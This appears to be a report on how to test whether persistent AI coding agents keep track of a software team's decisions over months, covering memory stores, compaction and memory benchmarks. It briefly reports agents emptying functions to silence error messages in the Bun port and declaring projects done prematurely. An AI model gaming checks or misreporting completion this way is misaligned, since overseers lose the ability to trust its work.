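# Testing whether an AI agent can keep up with a software team over a project of several months

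## What a persistent agent is and what "months-long" means

A persistent agent is an AI system that works on the same project over many separate runs and carries information from one run to the next. This report covers agents that write software. Each uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to read files, edit code, run tests and answer colleagues. To keep up with a team for months, an agent has to write good code and also base its work in summer on what people discussed and settled in spring, for the right reasons.

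### A design rejected in week 2

Suppose a team is building an appointment app for forty clinics. In week 2, a developer suggests copying every clinic's calendar into the app's own database each night to make pages load faster. The others reject the idea after ten minutes in the team chat. Receptionists change the calendars by phone all day, so a nightly copy would be wrong by mid-morning and patients would be double-booked. The app will query each clinic's system live instead. Nobody records the rejected idea in a ticket or document, since it leaves nothing to build.

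In week 14, the product manager asks the agent for a search that shows the next free appointment across all clinics. Live queries to forty systems are slow, so the obvious remedy is to keep a local copy of the calendars.

A good colleague would stop there, remember that the team had already turned this idea down and why, and check whether the reason still holds. Perhaps the clinics' software can now send updates as changes happen. She might propose searching a copy but confirming the slot live before booking it, and she would take that proposal to the people who rejected the first version.

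An agent without the memory builds the nightly copy, perhaps with clean code and passing tests. A reviewer who joined in week 9 sees nothing wrong and approves it. The team discovers the mistake when two patients turn up for the same appointment. An agent that remembered the decision but not the reason for it would rule out any local copy, even a version that meets the old objection.

A design that a team turns down leaves no code behind, so the only trace of it is in the team record, which is everything a project leaves in writing: chat, tickets, meeting notes, reviews, commits (saved changes to the code) and documents. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that an assistant inside a code editor has only a few open files and the current request, and lacks the conventions and earlier decisions that a developer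 picks up over months. When people build software by chatting with an assistant, the reasoning behind a change stays in a chat log that hardly anyone keeps. The paper is conceptual and rests mostly on practitioners' reports, so it is better evidence for this description than for how often the problem occurs.

### From one session to the next

In ordinary use, the model itself retains nothing from a project. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) calls language models static because their parameters cannot be updated quickly. Coding agents therefore save what they need to remember as text outside the model.

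That text reaches the model through the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. Its size is measured in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, the window holds the user's instructions, the files the agent has read and its own replies. Anthropic gives a size of one million tokens for many of its recent models. A session is one continuous run of the agent, and it ends when somebody stops the agent or restarts it with an emptied window. (Anthropic's engineers also use "session" for a stored log of events.) Each new session starts with a fresh window, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. So even if the agent followed the chat in week 2, it loses the exchange about nightly copies when that session ends, unless the agent or a person has saved it. The agent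 may also have trouble recalling the exchange before the session ends. Anthropic warns in its guide to context engineering that models may gradually become less precise at picking out details as the context grows.

Sessions often outgrow the context window. The harness (the software that gives the model tools, runs its sessions and manages its memory) then replaces older text with a shorter summary so that work can continue. This is called compaction. Right afterward, Claude Code rereads up to five of the session's most recently modified files, but a file of more than 5,000 tokens returns only as a path. The project's main instruction file also reloads, while rules that belong to one subfolder return only when the agent next touches a matching file. The remark in the chat survives only if the summary includes it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls such choices irreversible and says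 it is hard to know which tokens later work will need.

Some harnesses clear the window completely and start a fresh agent from a handoff file. The new agent has only that file and the code, so anything missing from both is lost. Anthropic explained in a March 2026 post on harness design that it used resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as the window filled, and compaction did not fix this. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so Anthropic's engineer dropped the resets and used compaction to keep one long session going.

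Notes in the repository, the shared store of a project's code and its history of changes, last longer. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, a post of November 2025, describes what happened without them. The company ran Opus 4.5 in a loop over many windows with little more than a request to build a clone of the claude.ai website. The agent tried to do too much at once and ran out of window halfway through a feature, so the next session had to guess what had been done. Later in the project, a new session would see that a good deal had been built and declare the job done. In response, Anthropic had the first session write a setup script, a progress log and a list of over 200 features, all marked as failing. Each later session read the log and the change history, made some progress and updated the notes. Anthropic still describes consistent progress across many windows as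 an open problem, although VentureBeat reported that the company believed it had solved it.

Notes like these record what works and what remains to be done, so they have no obvious place for a design that the team decided against. Somebody could add a line such as "No nightly copies of clinic calendars, they cause double bookings" to CLAUDE.md, the file of standing instructions that people write and Claude Code loads at the start of every session. But Anthropic advises teams to keep each such file under 200 lines, since the agent follows longer ones less reliably, and fourteen weeks of decisions will not fit. The file may also still contain a superseded decision, one that held for a time before the team replaced it, alongside its replacement. Anthropic says that when two rules contradict each other, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

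The agent can also save notes for itself in a memory store, which is a set of files or a database outside the model that it can read later. Claude Code keeps notes on users' corrections and preferences, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes into each session. According to *Claude Code Memory*, a set of third-party notes on the product, the rest is in topic files that the agent opens when needed, and the whole store stays on one machine. The agent on a colleague's laptop would therefore start without it.

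Hu and colleagues divide the life of a memory into three operations, and the week 2 decision can get lost in any of them. The first, formation, selects what to save from the stream of events. This is difficult because, as Anthropic's summary of a newer post says, Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. The second, evolution, merges entries, resolves conflicts and discards what looks useless. One example is "dreaming", which Anthropic introduced as a research preview in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). It is a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and the memory store, extracts patterns and tidies the store, with or without a person's approval. It is meant to find things like recurring mistakes, so it might well miss a decision that a team made once, in ten minutes.

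Retrieval is the third operation, and the survey writes it as a function:

*m* = *R*(*M*, *o*, *Q*)

Here *M* is the content of the store, *o* is what the agent currently sees, *Q* is the task description, and *m* is the retrieved text. In week 14, both *o* and *Q* concern a search for free appointments and neither mentions nightly copies, so a good match depends on how someone worded the entry twelve weeks earlier. Some systems also retrieve only once, at the start of a task. The agent has not yet thought of a local copy at that point, so it has no reason to look for objections to one.

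A harness can keep almost everything. Anthropic's Managed Agents service stores every event in a log outside the context window, and the agent can fetch any part of it, so compaction destroys nothing permanently. But the agent still has to suspect that week 2 contains something relevant and retrieve it, and if nobody connected the team's chat to the harness, the exchange never entered the log. Díaz and colleagues cite a formula that practitioners use, agent equals model plus harness. It is useful for judging a test because the same model may keep the decision under one harness and lose it under another.

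### Three lengths

"Months-long" can mean that a job would take people months of labour, that months pass on the calendar, or that the project accumulates months of history. In an ordinary team the three go together, so people rarely distinguish them. With agents, one can occur without the others, and the port of Bun in 2026 is the clearest case so far.

Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, and Anthropic has owned it since December 2025. Its creator used Claude to translate the whole program from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (jarred, 2026) counts 535,496 lines in the original, excluding comments, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code thoroughly would have needed about a year. That is more than 5,000 hours of human labour. The port took 11 calendar days, from 3 May until the merge on 14 May, with about 64 instances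 of Claude working at the peak, and cost around $165,000 at list prices.

The agents needed very little history by comparison. Before the work began, the engineer spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns of one language into the other, and Claude wrote the results into a guide that the later agents followed. A second file listed how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Everything else they needed was in the old code and in a test suite with over a million checks. When the agents got in each other's way, or emptied functions to silence error messages, the engineer changed the instructions and the next round of agents worked from the new ones, so nobody had to recall a conversation.

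The account comes from an employee of the company that sells the model, and the year of labour is an estimate of work that was never done. Still, the code is public, and the port now runs inside Claude Code. The post also lists 19 known regressions, one of which bears on memory. An agent had put in a placeholder number, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. The placeholder stayed, and real projects hit the limit it set. So even within 11 days, the agents failed to follow through on an intention that one of them had written down.

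A project can also last for months but involve little work. A volunteer who looks after a small library for one evening a month puts in perhaps 20 hours over half a year. That leaves little history, but in those six months people still leave, other software changes, and decisions lapse. The agent changes too. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while its engineer was still simplifying the harness built for Opus 4.5. An agent that starts a project in week 2 may run on a different model by week 14, with only its files carried over.

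Volume of history is the measure of length that people most often leave out, and a rough calculation shows why it should be reported separately. Suppose eight people each write 30 chat messages of 40 tokens on each of the 80 working days in sixteen weeks, for a total of about 770,000 tokens. Three hours of transcribed meetings a week, at perhaps 12,000 tokens an hour, add nearly 580,000. The total of about 1.3 million exceeds a context window of one million tokens before the agent has opened any code. The history of a quieter team of four might fit easily. Two projects of equal calendar length can therefore put very different loads on an agent's memory, so readers can't tell from "four months" alone how much history the agent had to handle in a test.

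In the clinic case, the new search might take two days' work. The difficulty comes from the twelve weeks in between and everything people wrote during them.

### Taking part in a project

Bun's agents completed a long task, but they arguably did not take part in a project in the sense that matters for the clinics. An agent takes part in a project in that sense when the requirements change while it works, other people make decisions it must follow, and it receives information it did not ask for and may not need until much later.

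When requirements change, the agent cannot judge all later work by its first instructions. The port had a fixed target because the new program had to behave like the old one and pass the same tests. In the clinic project, the right answer in week 14 depends on what the team wanted in week 2, what it wants now, and whether anyone changed their mind in between.

An agent on a team also has to follow decisions made by other people. A security officer can forbid something in a meeting that the agent did not attend, and the agent has to find out, comply, and know whom to ask when the ban gets in the way. Using several agents does not by itself create this situation. Anthropic's application builds used one agent to plan, one to write code and one to check it, and the last two negotiated what "done" would mean before each stage, but no outside party ever overruled them.

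Information an agent didn't ask for probably puts the heaviest demand on its memory. During the port, the agents mostly found what they needed by compiling the code or running a test and reading the errors. But the argument about nightly copies came up in a chat while the agent was doing something else, such as fixing a login page. Nothing marked it as important, and no task at the time depended on it.

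The boundary is a matter of degree. Bun's engineer stepped in and changed the rules several times, which is a little like having a colleague. Plenty of work in real teams consists of self-contained tickets that an agent can finish alone without knowing the project's history. A four-month project may contain only a few moments like the one in week 14, and a test has to observe the agent during one of them.

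## Why memory of team discussions is thought critical, and who doubts it

Moments like the one in week 14 may be rare, so the case for testing an agent on them depends on how much it harms a team when the agent gets one wrong. People who call memory critical usually argue that much of what governs a program consists of reasons, rejected options and agreements between people, which are not in its code. Developers who don't know about them repeat work that colleagues have already done, or break constraints that nobody mentioned. They expect an agent to do the same, and conclude that it cannot replace a team member however well it codes.

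It doesn't quite follow that memory of team discussions is critical. An agent could look up a decision in the team record or ask a colleague instead of remembering it. Its mistakes could also be minor enough that a team tolerates them in return for fast code. Most doubters accept that unwritten knowledge matters, but they dispute whether agents have to remember it between sessions, or whether forgetting does enough damage to limit their usefulness.

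### What human teams keep in their heads

The computer scientist Peter Naur made the best-known case for the importance of unwritten knowledge in his essay *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that programmers mainly build a theory in their heads of how the program relates to the world it serves, why each part is the way it is, and how the program could accommodate a change. He considered the code and documents by-products, and thought nobody could fully rebuild the theory from them.

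Naur drew on two cases. In the first, a group that had written a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) handed it to another group, which wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The new group received the code, full documentation and personal advice, but several of its main proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had and added patches that would have wrecked its simple structure. The original group saw this at once and found solutions within the structure. Years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the original group's advice, the old design was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective. In the second case, the long-standing programmers of an industrial monitoring system of some 200,000 lines diagnosed faults almost entirely from their own knowledge of it. Naur measured nothing in either case,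 but the first suggests that good documentation is not enough.

Bill Curtis, Herb Krasner and Neil Iscoe interviewed staff on 17 large projects for *A Field Study of the Software Design Process for Large Systems* (1988). They found that only a few exceptional designers understood the application domain, meaning the business the software is for, and the rest of the team relied on them. In the clinic project, an example of such knowledge is that receptionists change calendars by phone all day, which even a very good programmer could easily not know.

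Thomas LaToza, Gina Venolia and Robert DeLine ran two surveys and eleven interviews at Microsoft for *Maintaining Mental Models* (2006). About two thirds of survey respondents said that understanding the reasons behind a piece of code was a serious problem. Developers found those reasons by exploring the code and interrupting colleagues, then mostly kept the answers in memory, so the next person had to interrupt someone again. These are self-reports from one company, from a time when a smaller share of team discussion happened in writing.

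In *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (2016), Peter Rigby and colleagues tried to measure how much knowledge a project loses when developers leave, using the change histories of Google's Chrome browser and of a project at the telecommunications company Avaya. They counted source files as abandoned when the developers responsible for them left, and used methods from financial risk analysis to describe how the losses varied. Both projects were exposed to losses more than three times the expected loss, so turnover may do little harm for a long while and then a great deal at once. Authorship is only a rough measure of knowledge, though. The developer who talked the clinic team out of nightly copies wrote no code in doing so, so this method would not count her knowledge of that decision as lost if she left.

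All of this evidence concerns people, who get tired of reading and don't like to interrupt. An agent can reread months of chat on request. So the studies are stronger evidence that a team needs this knowledge than that an agent has to remember it.

### METR's maintainers and contractors

A small experiment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, comes closer to measuring the value of knowing a project. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines context as knowledge that experienced employees use but that is not in the task description and that most outside experts lack. For example, a maintainer might guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, or know the organisation's priorities well enough to choose between a quick patch and a thorough repair. METR measures an AI's time horizon, meaning how long a task it can complete, on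 tasks designed to need little of this context.

For the experiment, METR used tasks that did need it. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives the details. METR took five recent issues from one of its own repositories, all work that its staff had to do. It recorded how long the repository's maintainers needed and had outside contractors attempt the same issues. Maintainers then graded the results as they would a colleague's code. A change scored 0 if it needed fundamental rework, 0.25 if it needed minor fixes before merging, 0.75 if they could merge it despite small flaws, and 1 if they could merge it as it stood. One issue contained two unrelated pieces of work, which made six tasks, but the paper gives contractor times for only four.

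| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1, a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 1 |
| Issue 8, reweighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different task) | 14 | 1 |
| Issue 11, comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

The often-repeated figure of 5 to 18 times is therefore right, but it is based on four attempts. The lowest ratio comes from a contractor whose fix wasn't ready to merge after 113 minutes, so the true gap on that issue was probably wider.

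The contractors needed 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes more than the maintainers, so the difference in minutes is nearly constant, unlike the ratios. That would fit contractors needing about 80 minutes to find their way around an unfamiliar repository, whatever the task. The ratios are so large mainly because most of the fixes took a maintainer five minutes. On a two-day job, the same 80 minutes would hardly matter. The one task that could have helped to settle this took a maintainer 235 minutes, and the paper reports no contractor time for it. With only four data points, the extra time could be fixed or could grow with the length of the task.

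Some of the gap also came from contractors' unfamiliarity with the tools or methods in the code, rather than with the project. They sometimes asked what DVC was (a program for keeping track of data files) or had to remind themselves what bootstrapping means in statistics. The three AI models that METR tried, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. None of them completed Issue 11 in about 30 runs, though it asked only for simple comments. Those models date from 2024 and current ones are far stronger, so the runs are better evidence that this kind of failure can happen than of how often it happens today.

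When different maintainers graded the same work, their scores correlated at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors. People who don't know a project, like the reviewer who joined the clinic team in week 9, apparently have trouble judging whether a change fits it.

Knowing a repository can make short tasks much faster. How much of that speedup comes from remembering discussions is unknown, because Kwa and colleagues did not separate it from familiarity with the code. Their experiment also mostly measured delay. A contractor who knows she is lost will search for another hour and find what she needs, but the agent in week 14 has no indication that anything is missing, and so no reason to search.

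### Learning on the job

The public argument about AI is mostly about continual learning, a model's ability to go on learning after its release. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who made it popular, argues in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they go. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most mental work.) A language model, he says, has only the abilities it came with, and users can only rewrite its instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong.

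His evidence is the more than one hundred hours he spent trying to build AI tools for his own podcast, where he still employs human editors because he can't get a model to learn his preferences. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI hired for a white-collar job would, after six months, understand the job as well as a person would.

Patel is less sure about software. He reports that Claude Code will often reverse an optimization they had worked hard on together because the explanation was lost in compaction, which is a small-scale version of the clinic failure. Yet he expects text summaries to be brittle mainly outside software engineering, which he considers a very text-based field. His example is compatible with that view if we distinguish skills from reasons. Nobody can write down how to play the saxophone, but a reason such as "We load these records in batches because one at a time took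 nine seconds" fits on a line. A team that argues about a design has already put its reasons into words, so they are probably the easiest part of a project's knowledge to save as text. It is harder to save knowledge of which shortcuts a certain reviewer will accept.

He returned to the subject in 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, and still doubts that a model can accumulate skills by passing itself notes. This could show up in a long trial. An agent with excellent notes would respect every recorded decision, but reviewers would be correcting it for the same sort of clumsiness in month four as in month one, while a human newcomer needed less and less correction. If the agent's corrections fell off as fast as the newcomer's, with no change to its weights, that would count against him. (Weights are a model's parameters, the numbers that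 training adjusts.)

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) attaches scores to a similar view. It scores AI models out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten abilities taken from a theory of human intelligence. One of the ten is long-term memory storage, which is separate from working memory and from retrieving things already known. Its points are split into 4 for linking pieces of information, 3 for recalling the gist of events and 3 for recalling things word for word. One sample task is to format a balance sheet to a new standard discussed earlier in the week, which is close to what a colleague on a software team has to do. GPT-4 scored 27 in total and GPT-5 scored 57, but both got 0 for storage. In August 2026, the paper's website still listed only those two models, so it has no scores for anything a team would choose today.

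A persistent agent built on GPT-5 might still remember some things despite the zero here. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and searches of outside stores as "capability contortions", ways of using one strength to cover for a weakness elsewhere. But a tester who cares about the clinic calendars has no reason to exclude them, because the patients get their appointments if the agent finds the week 2 exchange in a file and acts on it. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that their definition does not directly predict which jobs AI will automate.

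Their way of adding up the points raises a more useful question. A sum lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, and a model with no storage at all could still score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a model would suffer from a kind of amnesia and that the total would hide it. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines the same scores in other ways, including the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root:

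*G* = (*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

GPT-5's four parts of working memory, for example, stand at 100, 0, 25 and 50 percent of their maximum. The ordinary average is 43.8 and the geometric mean is 1.9. (Strictly it should be 0, so the calculation evidently puts a tiny number in place of the zero.)

If memory is critical, better coding cannot make up for forgotten decisions, and a team's work depends on something closer to the product of coding ability and memory than to their sum. Choosing either formula assumes the answer, so the claim would have to be tested by observing real work. Testers would compare agents of different coding ability that forget the same things, and see whether the better coders do less damage.

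Researchers also disagree about how soon models will learn continually. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) call storage the most uncertain of the remaining gaps but think one advance on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024 may close it. Adam Khoja also co-authored the definition. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new learning to overwrite what a model already knows. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from early 2026, describes Nested Learning, a Google method in which some parts of a model update quickly while others hold steady. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication that this probably just makes the model forget a little less.

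If such methods reach products, they will complicate testing, because an agent that updates its weights as it works will be a different system by the end of a four-month trial. At Davos, the computer scientist Yejin Choi made the related point that safety tests from before a model's release might no longer be valid, Transformer reports.

### Fitting the project into the context window

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that continual learning is as hard as it looks. In an August 2025 interview that Khoja and Hiscott quote, he said that models already learn within the context, and that developers might train them specifically for this. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted, according to Transformer, that somebody would solve the problem in a satisfying way in 2026. Both men work for a company that sells these models, and the quotations don't include supporting evidence.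 Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI also expects that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

The Dwarkesh Podcast essay rejects this idea but gives its most concrete form. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become worth having. On this view, a model with a large enough context window could read a record of those six months at the start of every session and never need to change its weights.

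This is plausible for the clinic project. An eight-person team's chat and meetings come to about 1.3 million tokens in sixteen weeks, by the previous section's estimate. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, had room for roughly 2 million, according to Transformer. Everything the team said could fit, though perhaps not with the code as well.

The model might not use such a long context properly. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay quotes Amodei himself as saying that a model may get worse when it has to serve longer contexts than it trained on. Long contexts also take a lot of computer memory. Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its window, so 1.3 million tokens would take up about 416 gigabytes for a single agent on a single project. Newer designs need less, and Patel doesn't think the architecture is the real obstacle.

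His deeper objection is that people learn a job by condensing their experience into a few insights, rather than by keeping a transcript of every day. He would like models to do the same through on-policy self-distillation, in which the developer trains the base model to make the predictions it would have made with the whole session in its context. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent could work alongside someone for a week, get a thumbs up, and absorb what it learned into its weights. This may well be how an agent gets better at its job, but it seems less suited to the nightly copies, where the agent needs one particular fact and the reason for it. Condensing a week into a few insights could easily drop both.

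Hendrycks and colleagues say that long contexts fail to scale to tasks with days or weeks of accumulated context, and Khoja and Hiscott call them impractical over weeks or months. Neither text supports this with an experiment on a team's history. A tester could check it fairly easily by putting the whole team record in the context window, asking for the free-appointment search, and comparing the result with a run in which the agent sees only the ten-minute exchange from week 2. If both runs avoid the nightly copy, even as the record grows from one month to four, Amodei's side has a good case. If only the agent with the short extract avoids it, having the information in the window was not enough.

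### Getting by without it

One can also accept that agents forget but deny that it matters much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in Transformer, thinks that models stuck without continual learning would still be transformational. An agent working on software can also fail because it misreads a request, plans badly or doesn't check its work, and its developers can gradually reduce such failures without giving it anything like human learning. If most tickets are self-contained, an agent with no memory could handle those and leave the few that depend on the project's history to people.

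*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* contains a stronger version of this idea. New employees tend to become productive after about a month, so an AI that can handle month-long tasks might be able to acquire context the way they do. Memory would then improve with general ability and need no separate solution. But the agent would have to notice that it lacks context, and the models METR tested were poor at that. They tended to assume they knew how to do a task and looked for information only after an attempt had failed. The nightly copy passes its tests, so no failure would prompt them to look.

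A team that wants to divide the work will find it hard to tell which tickets depend on history. The free-appointment search, for example, looks self-contained to anyone who wasn't there in week 2. To measure how much this matters, a tester could give the same typical series of tickets to a weaker model with the full history and a stronger model without it, then compare how much of each model's work the team later has to undo. If the stronger model did at least as well, it would be hard to argue that memory of team discussions is critical.

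### A well-kept written record

The last group of doubters thinks that a team should fix its record rather than worry about the agent's memory. This group includes Díaz and colleagues, whose paper on coding assistants appeared in the previous section. They describe a method in which the team keeps specifications under version control, and agents derive code, tests and documentation from them. A newcomer learns the project by reading the specifications. It would then hardly matter whether the agent that gets the request in week 14 was around in week 2. The specifications would also help the reviewer who joined in week 9, and the team would keep them after a change of model, whereas it would lose anything stored in the old model's weights.

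This idea is attractive, but Díaz and colleagues say they haven't validated it. The older studies give some reason for doubt. Naur's second group had full documentation and still proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure if the original group hadn't caught them, and the Microsoft developers found their design documents inadequate. But an agent can do things those people wouldn't, such as reading every specification before every task, following the team's chat and drafting an entry whenever someone turns an idea down. It would still have to recognise in week 2 that a ten-minute exchange is worth an entry.

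Keeping the record accurate may be harder than writing it. Díaz and colleagues cite a report by the company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers, which associates AI adoption with 98% more merged code changes and a 91% increase in review time. People who can barely keep up with code review may not check the specifications too. An agent that treats the record as authoritative could then follow a superseded decision, which is arguably worse than having no record of it.

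One could test this position by starting a fresh agent every week with only the record and comparing it with an agent that has been on the project from the beginning. The test should count decisions the team wrote up separately from those it only talked about. If the fresh agent goes wrong only on the unwritten decisions, the remedy is to write more down. If it also goes against decisions that the team documented along with their reasons, the result would repeat what happened with Naur's compiler.

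## What to observe and how to score it

Counting the decisions that an agent goes against is a start, but it misses much of what makes a teammate useful. An agent could respect every decision and still fail to deliver a fix it promised in week 5, or keep taking data protection questions to the wrong person, such as the designer. Tests that score each piece of work separately can't show these failures. In *From Task Executors to Research Partners*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2025) reviewed 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for AI systems in biomedical research and found that all of them covered isolated skills, such as analysing data or designing an experiment. None would show whether a system took a budget cut into account when it helped to write a proposal the following week.

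### Eight behaviours

For a software team, the ability to keep up with a project breaks down into at least eight behaviours that a tester can observe.

| Behaviour | When to look | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls who decided what | Someone asks about a past decision | The agent gives the right content and the right people |
| Uses the current decision | A task touches a decision that the team has since changed | The work follows the latest version |
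| Knows the reason and its limits | A new case differs from the one the team discussed | The agent applies the decision only where the reason still holds |
| Raises a past decision unasked | A request conflicts with a decision that nobody mentions | The agent brings it up before building anything |
| Doesn't rebuild or re-propose | A task invites something that already exists or that the team rejected | The agent reuses what exists, or explains what has changed since the rejection |
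| Keeps its own promises | The date or event that the agent named arrives | The agent delivers, or tells people that it won't |
| Says when it doesn't know | The team record contains no answer | The agent says so and doesn't invent one |
| Asks the right person | The agent needs a decision that it can't make itself | It asks whoever has the authority now |

Recall is the easiest of these to test, because the tester only has to ask, but it is a poor guide to the rest. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces 400 scenarios in which a user's remark makes an earlier one untrue without openly contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The two remarks come from separate chats in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, most of it about other things. Each scenario has three questions. In this example, the first asks directly whether the user still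 cycles to work. The second assumes they do and requests a maintenance plan for the bike they ride every day. The third requests a commuting plan without mentioning the bike or the leg.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing models and memory systems tested. In the easier scenarios, where both remarks concern the same fact, it got 92% right when asked outright, 71% when it had to apply the new fact unprompted, and only 30% when the question assumed the old one. In scenarios like the broken leg, where a change in one fact undermines another, the scores were 69%, 55% and 14%. Even in the easier scenarios, Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, scored 76% on direct questions but 4% on questions that assumed the old fact. These are conversations about everyday life, and newer models may well do better. But a tester who asked only direct questions would have reported 92% for a model that usually went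 along with outdated requests, which colleagues often make because they forget things too.

A tester who scores how often an agent raises past decisions without being asked should also record what share of its unprompted reminders were relevant to the task. An agent can score perfectly on the first measure by bringing up everything it has ever read, but people will soon stop reading its messages.

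Whenever the agent promises to do something, the tester has to add it to a list with the date or event that makes it due, such as "replace this placeholder when the real limit is known". Bun's agents left a placeholder of that kind in the code, and a tester with such a list would have caught it.

A test should include a few questions that the team record cannot answer, because an agent may not notice when it lacks information. The tester has to check the whole record to be sure the answers aren't there. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models 400 requests like "book that flight", and the models had to fill in the missing details from earlier conversations. The biggest errors came from details that nobody had specified, where the right answer was the tool's default setting. The models often failed to notice that these details were missing and made up something plausible.

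The right person to ask can change during a project. If the security officer leaves in week 11, an agent that writes to her in week 14 about a decision she made has correctly remembered who made it but asked the wrong person.

### Four places where memory fails

An agent may go against a decision because it never stored the decision, stored it but didn't find it, found it but didn't use it, or used an outdated version. A team would fix each of these problems differently, so a test should distinguish between them.

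To identify why an agent failed to apply a current decision, the tester needs the harness to provide a copy of the memory store as it was when the probe began and a log of the text that reached the context window. If the decision is missing from the store, the agent never stored it. If it is in the store but never reached the window, the search failed. If it reached the window but the work doesn't reflect it, the agent found it but didn't use it. If an older version was also in the window and the work is based on that version, the agent used an outdated decision. For an agent that works from one long window without a store, the tester needs only the log, which shows whether the decision survived compaction.

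An agent may follow the decision from week 2 because the change in week 10 never got into the store. This storage failure is easy to misclassify because the agent is also using outdated information. It seems best to classify each failure by the first point at which the current decision went missing, and to note separately whether an old version took its place.

Shi, Tang and Tung (2026), in *A-TMA*, trace errors in much the same way. They use "ghost memory" to mean old and current facts stored together with nothing to tell the agent which is which. In their test of 800 questions about current and past facts, the memory system Graphiti/Zep found suitable evidence for 71% but answered only 52% correctly. They then added a layer that marks old facts as superseded and labels search results as current, historical or part of a change. Accuracy on questions with conflicting facts rose from 48% to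 72%, though it fell slightly on the others. A very small model wrote the answers, so a stronger one might depend less on the labels.

Chao and colleagues found a similar gap in another memory system, LightMem. When a question required unprompted use of the new fact, the search returned that fact 68% of the time, and the system still failed in 79% of those cases. Part of the problem was how the system stored new facts. When a new fact arrived, the system usually found the old one it should replace, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for an update, so both versions usually stayed in the store. The researchers then built a prototype that identifies which older facts each new one invalidates as it arrives. With the same underlying model, overall accuracy rose from 8.7% to 68%. Unprompted use still reached only 32% in the easier scenarios and 43% in the harder ones, so keeping the store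 up to date doesn't guarantee that the agent will act on what it contains.

It is harder to say how much each kind of failure hurts performance. Shen and colleagues scored the details their models filled in from 0 to 100, with penalties for wrong and missing details. The models scored 10.0 without searching the history, 30.7 with the best search method, and 53.8 when given exactly the right evidence. Shen and colleagues conclude that search is the main bottleneck, but perfect search would add 23 points and still leave the models 46 short of full marks, so other failures may matter more. Some of that shortfall comes from invented defaults and errors such as mangled web addresses, and the models were from the Qwen2.5 family of 2024. Still, a better search tool could help a team less than the study's conclusion suggests.

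Agents can also find information and then fail to use it within a single session. In *Remember When It Matters*, a study from Meta, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this behavioural state decay. Something the agent has read or worked out stops influencing what it does next, even if it is still in the context window. In one of their cases, an airline customer claimed to have Gold status. The agent looked him up and found that he was a regular member, but still paid him compensation as a Gold member.

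Their remedy is a second agent that keeps notes and decides before each step whether to remind the first one of something. On 85 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's successes from 32 (37.6%) to 39 (45.9%). Claude Opus 4.6 gained two tasks, which could easily be chance. On 278 customer-service conversations, Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 55% to about 61%. But the second agent was Opus 4.6, a stronger model, and the rate was almost the same, 60.8%, when it gave reminders without keeping notes. Some of the gain therefore probably came from having a better model monitor the work. The version with notes did score higher when the three service areas were weighted equally, at 64.3% against 61.0%. These tests don't cover months of work, but they show why you can't tell whether a memory had any effect just from a log of what reached the context window.

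The mix of failures also depends on what the test asks for. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduces Memora, a benchmark of simulated conversations between a user and an assistant. Its longest version covers three months and averages almost 2,000 sessions per user. The paper sorts 75 errors by cause, 25 for each type of task. In recommendation tasks, 16 of the 25 errors came from preferences the user had since dropped. In recall tasks, 18 of the 25 came from finding only part of the information, as did all 25 in reasoning tasks. A test with only recall questions would therefore suggest that search is the main problem and miss most of the errors caused by outdated information.

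### Failures per opportunity

Over a project of several months, a tester will want a few running figures. Four are fairly easy to collect:

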